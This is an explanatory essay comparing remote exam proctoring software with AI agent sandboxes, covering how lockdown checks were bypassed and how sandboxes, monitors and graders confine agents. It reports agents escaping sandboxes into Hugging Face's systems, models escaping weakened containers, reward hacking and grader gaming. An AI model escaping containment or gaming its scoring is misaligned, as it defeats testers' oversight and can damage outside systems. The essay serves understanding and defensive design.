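# What cheating on remotely proctored exams shows about AI agent sandboxes

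## How exam lockdown software and agent sandboxes work

Remote proctoring means supervising an exam from a distance, by camera, microphone, screen recording, software flags or a live person. Universities and professional licensing boards use it for candidates who sit an exam at home. It often comes with a lockdown browser, which is software that blocks other programs, websites and system functions while a test is open. A proctoring suite combines lockdown, monitoring and identity checks in one product.

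AI developers and government testers face a problem similar to exam proctoring when they test agents, which are AI models that pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. Operators confine an agent to a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach or change. In both exams and agent tests, someone restricts a capable test taker, rewards a high score, and then has to decide whether the score was earned honestly. This comparison is an analogy rather than a finding of either field, and some parts of it fit better than others.

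The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, defines cheating in a way that fits both exams and agent sandboxes. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope for the task or against the task's rules, and it reaches the goal by a route the task should not permit. A bar candidate who reads a friend's message during the exam meets that definition, and so does an agent that looks up the answer to a puzzle it should have worked out. AISI uses the label without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone.

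### What a proctoring suite does

Before the COVID-19 pandemic, a computerised exam usually had a proctor in the room and ran on hardware that the institution controlled. Exams taken at home had neither. In *Watching the watchers*, Burgess, Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) studied the software that American law schools and bar exams used instead. They surveyed the top 180 US law schools and every state bar association, and found that four suites (Examplify, used by 99 schools, Exam4, Electronic Blue Book and ILG Exam360) served over 93% of the schools and all of the remote bar exams. The team then reverse-engineered the four programs. Their account describes the products as of 2022, and details may have changed since.

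Law is a useful case because the stakes of each exam are high. A single final exam usually decides at least 85% of a law school course grade, and grades weigh heavily in hiring. A student caught cheating may never practise. Errors in detection can therefore do serious harm, because a student who cheats undetected may go on to represent clients, and a false flag, which is a report of suspected cheating against an honest test taker, may keep that person out of the profession.

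Designers of exam software generally assume that students cheat by searching the internet, by opening files or programs on their own computers, or by consulting a device, a person or a printed page. Burgess and colleagues sort the countermeasures into computer monitoring, protection of the exam content, and identity verification.

When people talk about lockdown, they usually mean computer monitoring. Most of the suites install a background service with enough privileges to see what other programs are doing and shut them down. Two of the four suites check the running programs against a list of permitted ones throughout the exam and close everything else. The other two close programs on a forbidden list when the exam begins. A forbidden list is harder to get right, because whoever writes it has to guess everything a student might use, rather than just know what the exam and the operating system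 need. The suites also empty the clipboard, so that students can't paste in an essay written beforehand, and most of them cut the internet connection. One takes screenshots for a proctor to review afterwards.

All four suites also check whether they are running inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside a real one (the host) and has its own operating system, separate from the host's. One definition in *Virtual Machine (VM)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers the virtual hardware, the guest operating system and the applications running on it. Exam software inside a virtual machine can observe only the simulated computer, not the host. Vendors treat virtual machines as a threat because of this isolation, which sandbox builders rely on for protection.

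This monitoring mostly assumes that the student would open a browser if one were available, but will not tamper with the exam software itself. Burgess and colleagues make the assumption explicit by describing three adversaries: a law student who can adjust basic settings, a law student with a programming background, and an experienced reverse engineer, who can take a finished program apart and rebuild it. Few law students are experienced reverse engineers, but a student can hire one, and the researchers think budgets of up to several thousand dollars are realistic, given what a legal education costs.

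Exam software suites also have to protect the exam content, because the exam paper often reaches the student's laptop before the exam starts. They encrypt the file both while it travels from the vendor's server and while it sits on the disk, and a password unlocks it. This is meant to stop students from reading the questions early and preparing answers. In law exams, that is more plausible than copying from a neighbour, because answers run to several pages of prose and two identical ones would be obvious.

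Identity verification is meant to stop students from having someone else take the exam. All four suites require a login, and two also use facial recognition. The software converts the face in front of the webcam into a list of numbers, does the same for a trusted reference photo, and computes the distance between the two lists. It accepts the student if the distance is below a set threshold. A stricter threshold stops more stand-ins but also rejects more honest students. Examplify can repeat the comparison at intervals during the exam, in case someone else takes over the keyboard. In ILG Exam360, a human proctor makes the final decision over the webcam, much like an ID check at the door of an exam hall. Proctorio, which is not one of the four, compares a student's typing and mouse movements with the class average and sends unusual patterns to a human reviewer. Burgess and colleagues point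 out that this can produce false flags, since a student with a disability may type unusually for reasons unrelated to cheating.

### The layers of an agent sandbox

Coding agents read files, run commands and call outside tools, often with little or no human confirmation of each action. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) separates what a model decides, or what somebody persuades it to decide, from what happens once that decision reaches an operating system. Sandboxes address the second problem. They can block an action whatever the model decided, which matters because even a well-behaved model can do damage if the surrounding system permits it.

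The model itself usually sits outside the sandbox. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* (2025) describes how this works in Inspect, AISI's open-source framework for testing models. The model writes a command, and Inspect, which also runs outside the sandbox, sends the command in to be executed. The result goes back to the model, which writes its next command, and so on until the task ends or time runs out. AISI's *Sandboxing*, a page of the Inspect documentation, explains that tools that run arbitrary code are the ones that most need isolation. AISI classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the host is protected from the commands, and which outside systems the commands can contact over the network.

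Those commands run inside either a container or a virtual machine. A container is an isolated space for programs that shares the host operating system's kernel, the core program that manages memory, files and hardware for all other programs. *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security* (Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone, 2017) explains that each application in a container gets its own view of the operating system and can affect only itself, while the host's kernel supplies all the underlying functions. Sharing a kernel makes containers lightweight, but usually also makes them a weaker barrier than virtual machines. NIST's *Host operating system* gives one definition for the system beneath a set of virtual machines and another for a kernel that several applications share.

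A virtual machine runs its own kernel. Docker's *Isolation layers* documentation describes a product that runs each coding agent in a small virtual machine, where the agent cannot see the host's programs. Anthropic tells users of its coding agent, Claude Code, that a dedicated virtual machine gives the strongest separation available. Virtual machines start more slowly and need more maintenance, so testers tend to choose the level of isolation according to the risk. AISI's toolkit, for example, supplies containers for ordinary evaluations and virtual machines for high-risk ones.

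A sandbox also limits outbound access, which is any route, direct or through another service, by which a program inside can reach systems outside. A program with no internet connection of its own may still have outbound access if it can communicate with a neighbouring program that is connected. In Docker's design, ordinary outgoing traffic passes through a proxy, a relay program on the host that permits a connection only if a rule allows the destination. The proxy can also add passwords and access keys to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent can use an account without holding its credentials.

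An exam can usually be taken without the internet, but real programming depends on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code that developers download from public collections. Operators therefore give agents approved supporting services. OpenAI describes its own in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), written after agents under test escaped their sandboxes and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Each run had its own container with a command line, a browser and a way to install packages, and OpenAI controlled the network boundary separately from the container. Packages came from an internal store instead of the public collections. Some runs could also read web content through a central cache that restricted what they could fetch, while others were meant to have no internet access. Like a calculator allowed in a maths exam, the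 internal store is a deliberate exception, and it is safe only if it is useful for nothing beyond its intended purpose.

Logs and monitors record what the agent does inside these limits and check it for signs of trouble. Testers can keep every command and its result, and often the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts or answers. A proctor with a webcam recording has no comparable record of a student's reasoning. In its study of cheating, AISI gave the complete record of each run to a second language model, which labelled individual actions and the run as a whole. The researchers revised this monitor several times to reduce false flags, then estimated how much cheating it missed by checking it against cases that people had found by hand. OpenAI has connected similar monitors to an alert system and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after worrying activity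 surfaces, and to page them at any hour for the most serious alerts.

The last component is the grader, which is normally automatic because people cannot mark thousands of runs by hand. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the agent has to find a flag, a sequence of letters and numbers hidden somewhere in a simulated environment, which can be checked instantly. A correct flag proves that the agent has the string, but not how the agent got it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US government's counterpart to AISI, therefore asks that a scoring function capture what the evaluator intended and resist attempts to game it. It distinguishes two ways of cheating. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that reveals the answer. In grader gaming, the model exploits a gap in the scoring to do well without solving the task as intended.

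Researchers use an older and broader term, reward hacking, for earning the reward or score for a task without doing it as its designers intended. The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks, an automatic process scores the attempts, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If a shortcut earns a high score, training therefore makes the agent more likely to take it again.

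### Testing an agent and putting it to work

Operators use an evaluation sandbox to test an agent, often with some production safeguards switched off. They use a deployment sandbox to run an agent that does real work for a user. The two can use the same technology.

Testers sometimes remove safeguards when testing a model for dangerous abilities, because the safeguards can hide what the model is able to do. If a model has a filter that blocks attempts to break into computers and scores zero on a test of breaking into computers, the tester learns that the filter works on that test. The tester doesn't learn whether the model could have carried out the attack, or what harm it might do if somebody got past the filter. For this reason OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, without the classifiers that block risky cyber activity in its products. OpenAI uses such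 results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives the same reason for disabling developers' filters in its cybersecurity tests. AISI also gave models internet access in those tests, since a capable human attacker would have it. The reasoning is sound, but removing the filters leaves the sandbox and the monitors to stop harmful actions that the filters might have blocked.

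In deployment the operator can keep every layer on, and the aim is to limit the damage from a mistake, an attack or misbehaviour by the model while leaving the agent free enough to be useful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes three arrangements. When Claude runs code in the company's chat product, the code runs in a container on Anthropic's servers, with files that last only for the session. Claude Code works on a developer's own machine, where the sandbox lets it read files and change those in the project folder but denies network access by default, and the developer decides on exceptions. That sandbox cut permission requests by 84%. For Claude Cowork, which serves office workers, the agent's code runs in a virtual machine on the user's computer and can reach only the folders the user has shared. Anthropic chose between these designs partly according to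 who would approve the agent's actions. A developer can read and judge a shell command, but most office workers cannot, so the limits on Cowork have to work without relying on the user's judgement.

### Matching the parts

The comparison between exams and agents is weakest on ownership of the computer. A student at home usually owns the computer and decides what else is on it, so the exam vendor has to protect its program from the machine's owner. An agent doesn't own the machine its commands run on. The tester, or the user in deployment, controls the host and every layer above it, and the sandbox operator has to protect that machine from the agent's commands. Considering ownership alone, the sandbox should be much easier to secure.

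| Remote exam | Agent test | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Agent | **Main mismatch:** the student usually owns the computer, and the agent does not |
| Exam software | Sandbox | Exam software runs on the test taker's machine; a sandbox encloses the test taker's commands on somebody else's |
| Proctor | Monitor | A monitor can often read the agent's chain of thought as well as its actions |
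| Answer key | Hidden solution | A school can keep the key off the laptop; a flag may sit inside the environment the agent explores |
| Grade | Reward | A reward given in training also changes how the agent behaves later |

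## Three views on how to keep a test honest

People who run exams disagree about how much it matters that a student at home owns the computer. Some think that enough layers of software and monitoring can make a test at home about as secure as one in a test centre. Others think an exam body has to control the room and the machine, and in 2026 two large ones acted on that belief. A third group would change the test itself so that cheating is harder or helps less. None of these people was writing about AI agents, so applying their views to agent testing extends the analogy.

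### Layered security for tests at home

PSI, a company that delivers over 28 million tests a year, has argued for remote testing more fully than most. It has a stake in clients trusting its controls, but no simple stake in keeping candidates at home, because it also sells test-centre exams. Its security chief, Wallace Dalrymple, argues in the sponsored article *Remote or in person, assessments must be secure, fair* (October 2026) that layered security can widen candidates' choice and improve accessibility without reducing trust in the results.

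The reasoning behind this appeared in May. Dalrymple (2026), in *Remote vs Test Centre*, rejects the assumption "that location defines risk". Organised cheating services, paid stand-ins and AI tools exploit weak controls wherever they find them, and a test centre can have weak controls too. Dalrymple therefore asks clients to judge the whole set of controls, which he sorts into four layers:

- **Identity:** software compares the candidate's face, voice and typing rhythm with earlier records throughout the exam, instead of checking an ID card once.
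- **Environment:** a room scan, a lockdown browser and a second camera cover what the webcam misses.
- **Behaviour:** software picks out unusual conduct as it happens, and trained human proctors decide what to do about it.
- **Links between sessions:** analysts look for the same device or suspiciously similar answers across many candidates and dates.

The layers are supposed to work better together than apart. A glance away from the screen is weak evidence of cheating by itself, and so is a small mismatch in someone's ID. Suppose each of three warning signs appears in one honest candidate out of twenty. If the signs are independent, all three will appear together in only one honest candidate out of 8,000, so a proctor who waits for all three will accuse very few innocent people. But the signs may not be independent, because a poor webcam can both spoil the face match and make an honest candidate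 seem to look away.

ETS, the testing organisation that shares Dalrymple with PSI as security chief, reported that the two organisations had cut the average time to detect an impersonator from 64 days to one (ETS, 2026). The time from a test to the cancellation of a fraudulent score fell from 109 days to about 18. Human reviewers, working double-blind, have to confirm a suspected case several times before anyone acts on it. The figures are the companies' own, and they cover only one kind of cheating, impersonation, and only the impersonators who were caught. Cases have trended downwards, which ETS credits to deterrence, but they could also have fallen because the remaining impersonators became better at hiding.

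Dalrymple's most direct evidence is that the "variance" between remote and test-centre delivery in PSI's programmes has fallen below 5%, with similar incident rates in both. He doesn't define the variance. Incident rates count only what proctors noticed, so similar rates would show similar levels of cheating only if proctors noticed it equally well in both settings, which is disputed.

Dalrymple (2026), in *Future-ready assessment security starts with better questions*, concedes that "no delivery model will ever be 100% secure" and says security should be nearly invisible to honest candidates and burdensome for dishonest ones. This seems the right standard for a commercial exam, where someone may decide to study instead if cheating is burdensome enough.

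An agent tester who shared this view would let the agent use the internet or a package store when the task requires it, and would rely on the sandbox, logs and monitors together to catch misuse. The equivalent of Dalrymple's links between sessions would be comparisons across runs, since an odd command may look harmless until it appears in fifty of them.

### Controlling the room and the machine

The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), the world's largest accountancy body, with more than 500,000 students, came to the opposite conclusion. It had introduced online exams during the pandemic, but from March 2026 it moved most exams back to exam centres. According to the law firm Kingsley Napley's *Accountancy regulators confront AI cheating in exams* (2026), ACCA thought AI had pushed cheating to a "tipping point" at which remote exams had become too hard to police.

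ACCA's chief executive, Helen Brand, described the problem as a race. The Decoder's *AI fraud forces world's largest accounting body to end online exams* quotes her telling the Financial Times that "people who want to do bad things are probably working at a quicker pace". Dalrymple also thinks that an exam body that answers each new trick with a new countermeasure will always be behind. He proposes defending against broad kinds of attack, such as impersonation, whatever device the cheat uses, while Brand's remedy is to stop holding most exams in places where ACCA has so little control.

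Not all other professional bodies have followed. Kingsley Napley reports that the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales still allows some online exams, although it says very few high-stakes exams now rely on remote proctoring. The Association of Taxation Technicians kept its online exams, banned AI tools in them and required webcam monitoring. Penalties for breaking the rules include disqualification.

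In the United States, the Law School Admission Council (LSAC), which runs the LSAT admission test for law schools, made a similar choice to ACCA's. Until August 2026, candidates could sit the LSAT at home under a live remote proctor. Since then, nearly all of them have had to go to a test centre. Krinsky, LSAC's executive vice president, gave the reasons in *Evolving How We Deliver the LSAT to Increase Test Security*. LSAC expected test centres to deter cheating and reduce score holds, which delay candidates' results. It also expected fewer technical failures, because most of the few candidates who couldn't finish their test had been sitting it remotely.

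The change gives LSAC more practical control than any program on a student's laptop can. The test centre supplies the computer, so candidates cannot prepare it beforehand, and a proctor can watch the whole room. Krinsky still wrote that in-centre testing "is not a panacea" and that LSAC would keep investing in other security measures.

An agent tester already owns the machine, so for agents this view means controlling everything the machine can reach. The strictest version cuts off the internet and any shared service with internet access, and runs the agent in a virtual machine even where a container might be enough. OpenAI tightened its containment after its agents got into Hugging Face's systems.

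### What the score holds show

LSAC supported its decision by noting that remote candidates made up only about 40% of all test takers but accounted for the majority of score holds. These figures mean that a remote candidate was more than one and a half times as likely as someone in a test centre to have a score held.

A hold only delays a score while a question about it remains open, so it doesn't prove cheating. LSAC published the share of holds that came from remote tests, but not the share that ended in a finding of misconduct. More cheating at home could explain the remote share, but so could more false alarms in home testing.

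A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose 40,000 candidates take an exam at home and 60,000 take it in centres, one in a thousand cheats in each group, and every cheat gets a hold. Suppose also that ordinary events, such as a dropped connection or a voice in the next room, lead to holds for one in 100 honest candidates at home, and that other ordinary events do so for one in 200 in centres. The home group would then have about 440 holds (40 cheats and 400 honest candidates) and the centre group about 360 (60 cheats and 300 honest candidates). Remote candidates would have 55% of the holds even though both groups cheated at the same rate.

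The real numbers may be very different from these, and it is quite plausible that people cheat more at home, partly because someone who plans to cheat has a reason to choose the remote option. But the score-hold figure doesn't show how much more they cheat. It does support LSAC's other argument, because a delayed score hurts an honest candidate with an application deadline, and remote candidates had a disproportionate share of the delays.

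### Who loses when remote exams end

Moving an exam to a test centre burdens people who never cheated. LSAC allows exceptions for distance and for some disabilities, and it tried to estimate how many candidates would have to travel far. In the LSAC podcast *LSAT Delivery Changes Coming Soon* (2026), its director of test operations, Jackie Kumaran, said that 93% of those who took the November 2025 test within the United States lived within an hour of a test centre, and 99.7% lived within three hours.

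A domestic candidate can ask to test remotely if the nearest centre with free places is more than 180 miles or three hours away. In the November figures, which exclude candidates abroad, only 0.3% would qualify by travel time. Nearly 7% live between one and three hours away and generally have to make the journey. The trip is a modest burden for most people with a car, but a heavier one for somebody who has to pay for a hotel or miss a shift.

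LSAC first decides which accommodations to approve for a disabled candidate, then whether that person should test at home or in a centre. Someone who needs a human reader will usually test at home, because two people talking would disturb a shared room. The candidate has to find a suitable room and equipment, but can ask for a place in a centre if they can't. ACCA also makes exceptions for medical needs and for students with no exam centre available.

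Krinsky writes in *Registration Is Open for the 2026-2027 LSAT Testing Cycle* that everyone who still takes the LSAT at home faces "heightened security measures" and a live proctor. This is reasonable, since a cheat might try to claim an exception to test at home. It also means that disabled candidates make up a larger share of those under the closest remote surveillance, where they risk the false flags that Burgess and colleagues pointed out. Exam centres are also expensive to run, and Kingsley Napley's lawyers ask whether professional bodies can afford them in the long term.

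### Changing the task and the incentive

Universities are having a different version of this argument, because much of the work they mark is not proctored. In *Verifiable judgment*, Villena (2026), a Chilean economist and dean, cites a survey in which 94% of UK undergraduates used AI for assessed work, up from 88% a year earlier. Villena focuses on what this reveals about the assessments. If a machine can produce so much of the work, the assessments were probably never measuring what they should have.

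The dispute became public in November 2026, when the Office for Students (OfS), which regulates universities in England, published research and guidance on AI. Its *Making AI work for students* (2026), written with the sector body Advance HE, draws on conversations with over 300 students and staff. It concludes that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the skills the work should test, and that AI detectors don't reliably catch them. The OfS thinks assessments that keep AI out "will often be the most effective". Ofqual, a separate body, regulates exams and school qualifications in England. Its head, Ian Bauckham, has promised "far, far more scrutiny" of written coursework, according to Schools Week.

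Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams to ‘protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) presented the guidance as a call to consider returning to in-person and closed-book exams. Within a week, Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, argued in the same publication's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026) that a push back to in-person assessment would be the "worst thing" universities could do about AI, because analogue assessment is a poor test of students' skills. On this view, an exam hall result can be honest but not very useful if graduates will use AI at work and the exam shows only how they manage without it.

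The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. The OfS also welcomed assessments that ask students to apply knowledge to realistic problems and use AI responsibly, as long as careful design keeps them valid. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, points out that the word "traditional" appears only once in the OfS report, in a passing reference to the University of Melbourne. Rust agrees with the regulator that assessment must be robust, but warns against scrapping coursework and undoing decades of reform to make assessment AI-proof. Coate and the OfS still disagree, mostly about whether a university should use closed-room exams by default and justify the exceptions, or start from the work graduates will do.

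Students' incentives also matter. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), a companion article by officials of the OfS and Advance HE, describes students who felt pressed to use AI even when they doubted that it helped them learn, because it saved time or looked like the most reliable route to a good grade. Students were also frustrated that their universities seemed unable to tell human work from AI work. An honest student in that position may reasonably fear losing out to classmates who cheat. A lockdown browser does not reduce the pressure to use AI, but a task on which AI gives no unfair advantage might.

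Redesigning the task has limits. If a university permits AI, a student who uses it is no longer cheating in AISI's sense. But the university may know less about what the student can do alone, which can matter a lot for a future surgeon or accountant. A task that today's AI does badly may also be easy for next year's. Redesign costs money too. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, accepts that universities are responsible for their standards, but describes education leaders trying to work out a response without a roadmap and with little to invest.

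For agents, changing the task means writing tests whose answers the agent can't find in its environment, and giving no credit for shortcuts. Developers can also change the incentive more directly than a university can, because they set the training rewards, and OpenAI has changed its own training.

### Where the views fit together

Exam bodies often combine these approaches. LSAC requires most candidates to use a test centre and relies on live remote proctoring for the rest, so it needs Dalrymple's kind of security to work at least on a small scale. Dalrymple's layers are also useful inside a test centre, where a stand-in can still turn up with a convincing ID. ACCA is moving exams back to centres while revising its qualification to include more on AI and data science.

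The University of Bath combines these views in its "two lane model", which Fleming and Harrison-Graves describe. Every assessment must either take place in a closed setting without AI or assume from the start that students will use it. This rules out the weakest arrangement, in which a university forbids AI but cannot enforce the ban. Oral exams also fit more than one view. Fortune (2026) reported on American college instructors whose students submit perfect written assignments but can't explain them. "You won't be able to AI your way through an oral exam," said one instructor who had introduced an oral defence. An oral exam changes the task, and holding it face to face also lets the university control the room.

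The conflict is sharper where money is short or where an exam body has to set one rule for everybody. A candidate three hours from a test centre either may sit the exam at home or may not. Four questions divide the views:

1. **Who controls the computer?** Dalrymple treats the candidate's own laptop as a risk that other layers can offset. LSAC and ACCA have taken it out of most of their exams.
2. **Can an exam body cut off outside help?** A second camera may reveal a phone or another person in the room. If enough help gets past it, the case for test centres becomes much stronger, and so does the case for tasks on which help is worth less.
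3. **Does monitoring catch cheating?** Layered security depends on proctors catching most cheats without accusing many honest people, and neither PSI's incident rates nor LSAC's score holds show how often they manage it.
4. **What restrains a test taker who could cheat?** Dalrymple wants to make cheating expensive, and LSAC hopes that a test centre will deter it. Those who would change the task think that some of the pressure to cheat comes from the assessment itself.

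## Who controls the computer

Dalrymple, PSI's security chief, thinks other layers of security can make up for the risk of letting candidates use their own laptops. That depends on whether those layers get their information from the laptop. If the lockdown, the webcam feed and the list of running programs all come through a machine the student controls, a student who tampers with it may get past several layers at once, in which case those layers protect the exam little better than a single check would.

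Burgess and colleagues reverse engineered the four proctoring suites that dominate American law schools and remote bar exams. They then tried to get past the suites' checks in a simulated exam, and judged how skilled a student would have to be to do the same.

### Which checks failed

The study's detailed results cover four kinds of check, all on the student's computer. Virtual machine detection is the most important, because a student who defeats it makes the other checks largely pointless. In all four suites, it failed against a law student with a programming background, the middle one of the study's three adversaries.

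Examplify and ILG Exam360 also check that the camera and microphone are real devices, not programs imitating them. The same student could defeat that check. Exam4 and Electronic Blue Book use neither camera nor microphone, so they have no such check.

A student had to be able to program to get past a list of permitted programs. The researchers thought that most law students, with no programming experience, could get past a list of forbidden programs or the clearing of the clipboard. None of the four required the most skilled adversary, the experienced reverse engineer.

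Burgess and colleagues write that all the anti-cheating measures "can be trivially bypassed". This seems fair for the clipboard measure and a little strong for a check that only a programmer could defeat. Still, one programmer who gets past a check can sell the method to many students, so a vendor can't rely much on the fact that most law students don't program. The researchers also say that most of their techniques were already well known. Any competent security team would have expected these methods, yet they worked against products used in exams that determine who may practise law.

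The team did not investigate the Mac versions of the software. For legal and ethical reasons, they also did not probe the vendors' servers, so they couldn't say whether a vendor would have noticed something odd in the data it received. A live proctor might also notice a trick that worked in a simulated exam.

One weakness came from the schools' choices rather than the student's control of the laptop. Exam4 and Electronic Blue Book let each school decide whether to encrypt the exam paper on its way to the student, and Burgess and colleagues found several schools that had not turned encryption on.

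### Evidence from the student's own machine

The checks that failed have much the same design. The exam software gets information from the operating system, such as the type of processor, the connected camera or the open programs, and compares it with a list. This information is accurate on an honest student's laptop, but the student is the laptop's administrator and can change what it reports. The software usually has no second source to check the information against.

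Burgess and colleagues attribute the problem to "untrustworthy student hardware". They argue that a student with full administrative access can always get past the software, given enough time. Vendors can make an attack take more time and skill by disguising their code and making it harder to inspect, but the student still controls the laptop.

If a program can read a secret on the student's machine, the student can probably find a way to read it too. In one suite, the team recovered an encryption key from the installed program.

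A master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden reached a similar conclusion about a different product. Cronqvist and Kortesaari (2023), in *Securing Electronic Exam Environments*, studied Safe Exam Browser, an open-source lockdown browser. Chalmers students took their exams on their own laptops, but in a hall with invigilators, which should be an easier setting to secure than a bedroom. The thesis proposes eight design principles for exam software:

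1. The software must be able to prove to the exam server that the student is using a genuine, unmodified copy.
2. It must make sure that the server has checked this proof.
3. It must give every student the same access to materials.
4. It must keep suitable logs.
5. It must notice when a student does something unauthorised.
6. Its security must not depend on keeping its workings secret.
7. Security measures must not make large exams much harder to run.
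8. Security measures must not make the software much harder to use.

Safe Exam Browser did not meet six of the eight principles, and those six were the only ones that the students' attacks on the software could test. The other two concern scale and ease of use.

The first principle is the hardest to satisfy on an ordinary computer. A program that a student starts normally runs with that student's permissions, so if the program can produce a proof that it is genuine, the student can in theory produce the same proof without it. Adding more proofs of the same kind doesn't help. The sixth principle rules out hiding how the proof works. Cronqvist and Kortesaari cite a Danish monitoring program from 2019 whose makers kept the code closed and disguised. A high-school student reverse-engineered it anyway and found that it could be bypassed completely.

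The proposed remedy relies on a security chip, found in many laptops, that can hold a secret key without ever releasing it, even to the laptop's owner. When a student installs the exam software, the chip would create a key and sign a statement about what is on the machine. The exam server would check the signature, then encrypt the settings for each exam so that only that chip could unlock them, and only while the genuine software was running. If the chip worked as designed, the student could not make it sign a false statement, even though the student owns it.

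Cronqvist and Kortesaari did not have time to build this. Burgess and colleagues considered a related idea, a protected area inside the processor, and were less optimistic. They expected it to make the software harder to set up, and Intel had already announced that it was dropping its version from consumer chips after continuing security problems. Such hardware can reduce how much an exam body has to trust the student, but it requires trusting the chip maker.

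Safe Exam Browser has something similar on iPads, where the lock is part of Apple's operating system. Its developers say this gives a high level of security, even on iPads that belong to students. That is their own assessment, but the reasoning makes sense, because Apple decides how much of the operating system an iPad's owner can change. Ownership is therefore only a rough guide to how far an exam body can trust a device, and it is more useful to ask who can change the layer that a check relies on.

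### Updates since the studies

Burgess and colleagues presented their work at the USENIX Security conference in August 2022. Exam software changes several times a year, so a bypass that worked then may not work now. The team told the four vendors about the weaknesses and suggested fixes. None of the vendors seems to have published a detailed reply, and nobody seems to have published a retest of their software.

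Before the study came out, Sebastian Vos, chief executive of Examplify's maker, ExamSoft, wrote that the software "ensures the integrity of an exam" by restricting what the user's device can do. He wrote this in *Responding to Senators*, his summary of a reply the company sent to six US senators in December 2020. The study makes the word "ensures" hard to defend for the version of Examplify that Burgess and colleagues tested.

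ExamSoft has kept tightening those restrictions. In April 2025 it required users to install an update because Microsoft was about to release a Windows feature that records the screen so users can search it later with AI, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *Important ExamSoft* (2025). Students might have used the feature to keep copies of exam questions. This risk came from Microsoft's change to Windows and didn't require any tampering by students.

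That month ExamSoft also delayed the new version by a week while it tested a fix for false alarms, because in early testing the software had wrongly identified some Windows computers as virtual machines (Santa Clara University, *What is the latest warning or news from the exam taking software*, 2025). The University of Tennessee Health Science Center (UTHSC) later required its users to install another version by the end of March 2026. UTHSC's *Examplify Version Update to 3.10.0* describes the security changes in that version as critical to exam integrity. These notices show that ExamSoft is still working on its checks, but they don't show whether the weaknesses of 2022 remain.

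Other vendors are working on the same kinds of check. Talview's *Secure Browser Release Log* (2026) describes a June update that detects fake cameras the previous version could miss. In September, the proctoring company Honorlock rebuilt how its desktop program recognises unauthorised software. The same release reduced false flags, according to North Dakota State University's notice to instructors, *Honorlock Update Improves Exam Monitoring and Fixes Known Issues* (2026).

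Changes to Safe Exam Browser are easier to follow because its developers publish detailed release notes. The Chalmers students tested version 3.4.1 on Windows, and by November 2026 the current version was 3.10.3. Between those versions, the developers added checks on the integrity of each session, the digital signatures of other programs and the computer's hardware. They also fixed new weaknesses that a later group of students, at Eindhoven University of Technology, had found and reported, and thanked the students by name.

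The release notes also show that the developers strengthened virtual machine detection several times but had to correct false detections in at least three releases, including the most recent. Such a check can miss a dishonest student who has prepared the laptop carefully, yet stop an honest one whose hardware looks unusual. The developers also kept adding to the list of forbidden programs as they learned of more remote-control, chat and recording software.

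Two newer tools try to get evidence from outside the browser. The first is a program that invigilators can carry on a USB stick to check that a student's copy of the browser is genuine. The developers intend it for exams where candidates "have complete control over their systems". It still runs on the student's laptop, but an invigilator brings it and can look at the screen, which nobody can do at a home exam. The second is an integrity check on the exam server. Safe Exam Browser (2026) made it available to teachers in March, but only institutions that run the optional server can use it.

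### What honest students give up

Exam vendors partly compensate for their weak position by taking more control of the student's laptop. Burgess and colleagues point out that, outside exam software, surveillance this broad appears only in malware. In the versions they tested, Examplify's background service ran constantly, even when the program was closed. It kept a list of the applications in use, and during an exam the program sent logs from before the exam to the vendor. Exam4 and ILG Exam360 stopped their services when an exam ended normally, and Electronic Blue Book left no monitoring running once the student closed it.

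A student who wants to become a lawyer can hardly refuse the proctoring software. The licence terms forbid students from taking it apart to see what it does, and the privacy policies are too vague to make this clear. Many students probably don't know that the service can remain on the laptop after the exam. If the service has a security flaw, an attacker who exploits it gets the same broad access as the service.

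This monitoring might be acceptable if the software reliably stopped cheats, but a dishonest student with some technical help may escape much of what honest students accept in full. Burgess and colleagues recommend that schools offer an alternative, either a school-supplied computer or a paper exam with a live proctor. Their strongest recommendation, though, is to design assessments on which students gain less by cheating, with control of the machine as a fallback.

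Layered security still has value, but some layers deserve more weight than others. Comparing answers across many candidates relies on data that the exam body already holds and that a student can't edit afterwards. A second camera is at least a separate device. A lockdown browser and a webcam feed both depend on the laptop, so an exam body should not count them as two independent safeguards. These findings favour the approach of LSAC and ACCA for a bar exam, where a single bought bypass could put an unqualified person into practice. For a weekly quiz, a lockdown browser that stops casual searching may be enough.

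### What carries over to agent sandboxes

The way students cheat with virtual machines is no use to an agent in a test. A student puts the exam software inside the virtual machine and works outside it, with access to the rest of the laptop. An agent starts inside a container or virtual machine that the tester owns. If the agent started another virtual machine there, the programs in it would only be one level further inside the tester's system.

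Much like the exam software, an agent can see only what the simulated computer shows it, and the tester decides what that is. Exam vendors put a lot of effort into detecting whether their program is running in a virtual machine, but testers already know the agent is in one because they built it.

To reach the outside, an agent has to break through the boundary itself. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models could often get out of deliberately weakened containers, and that a newer model escaped at least once in every task. Owning the machine lets the tester build a strong boundary, but the tester still has to build it well.

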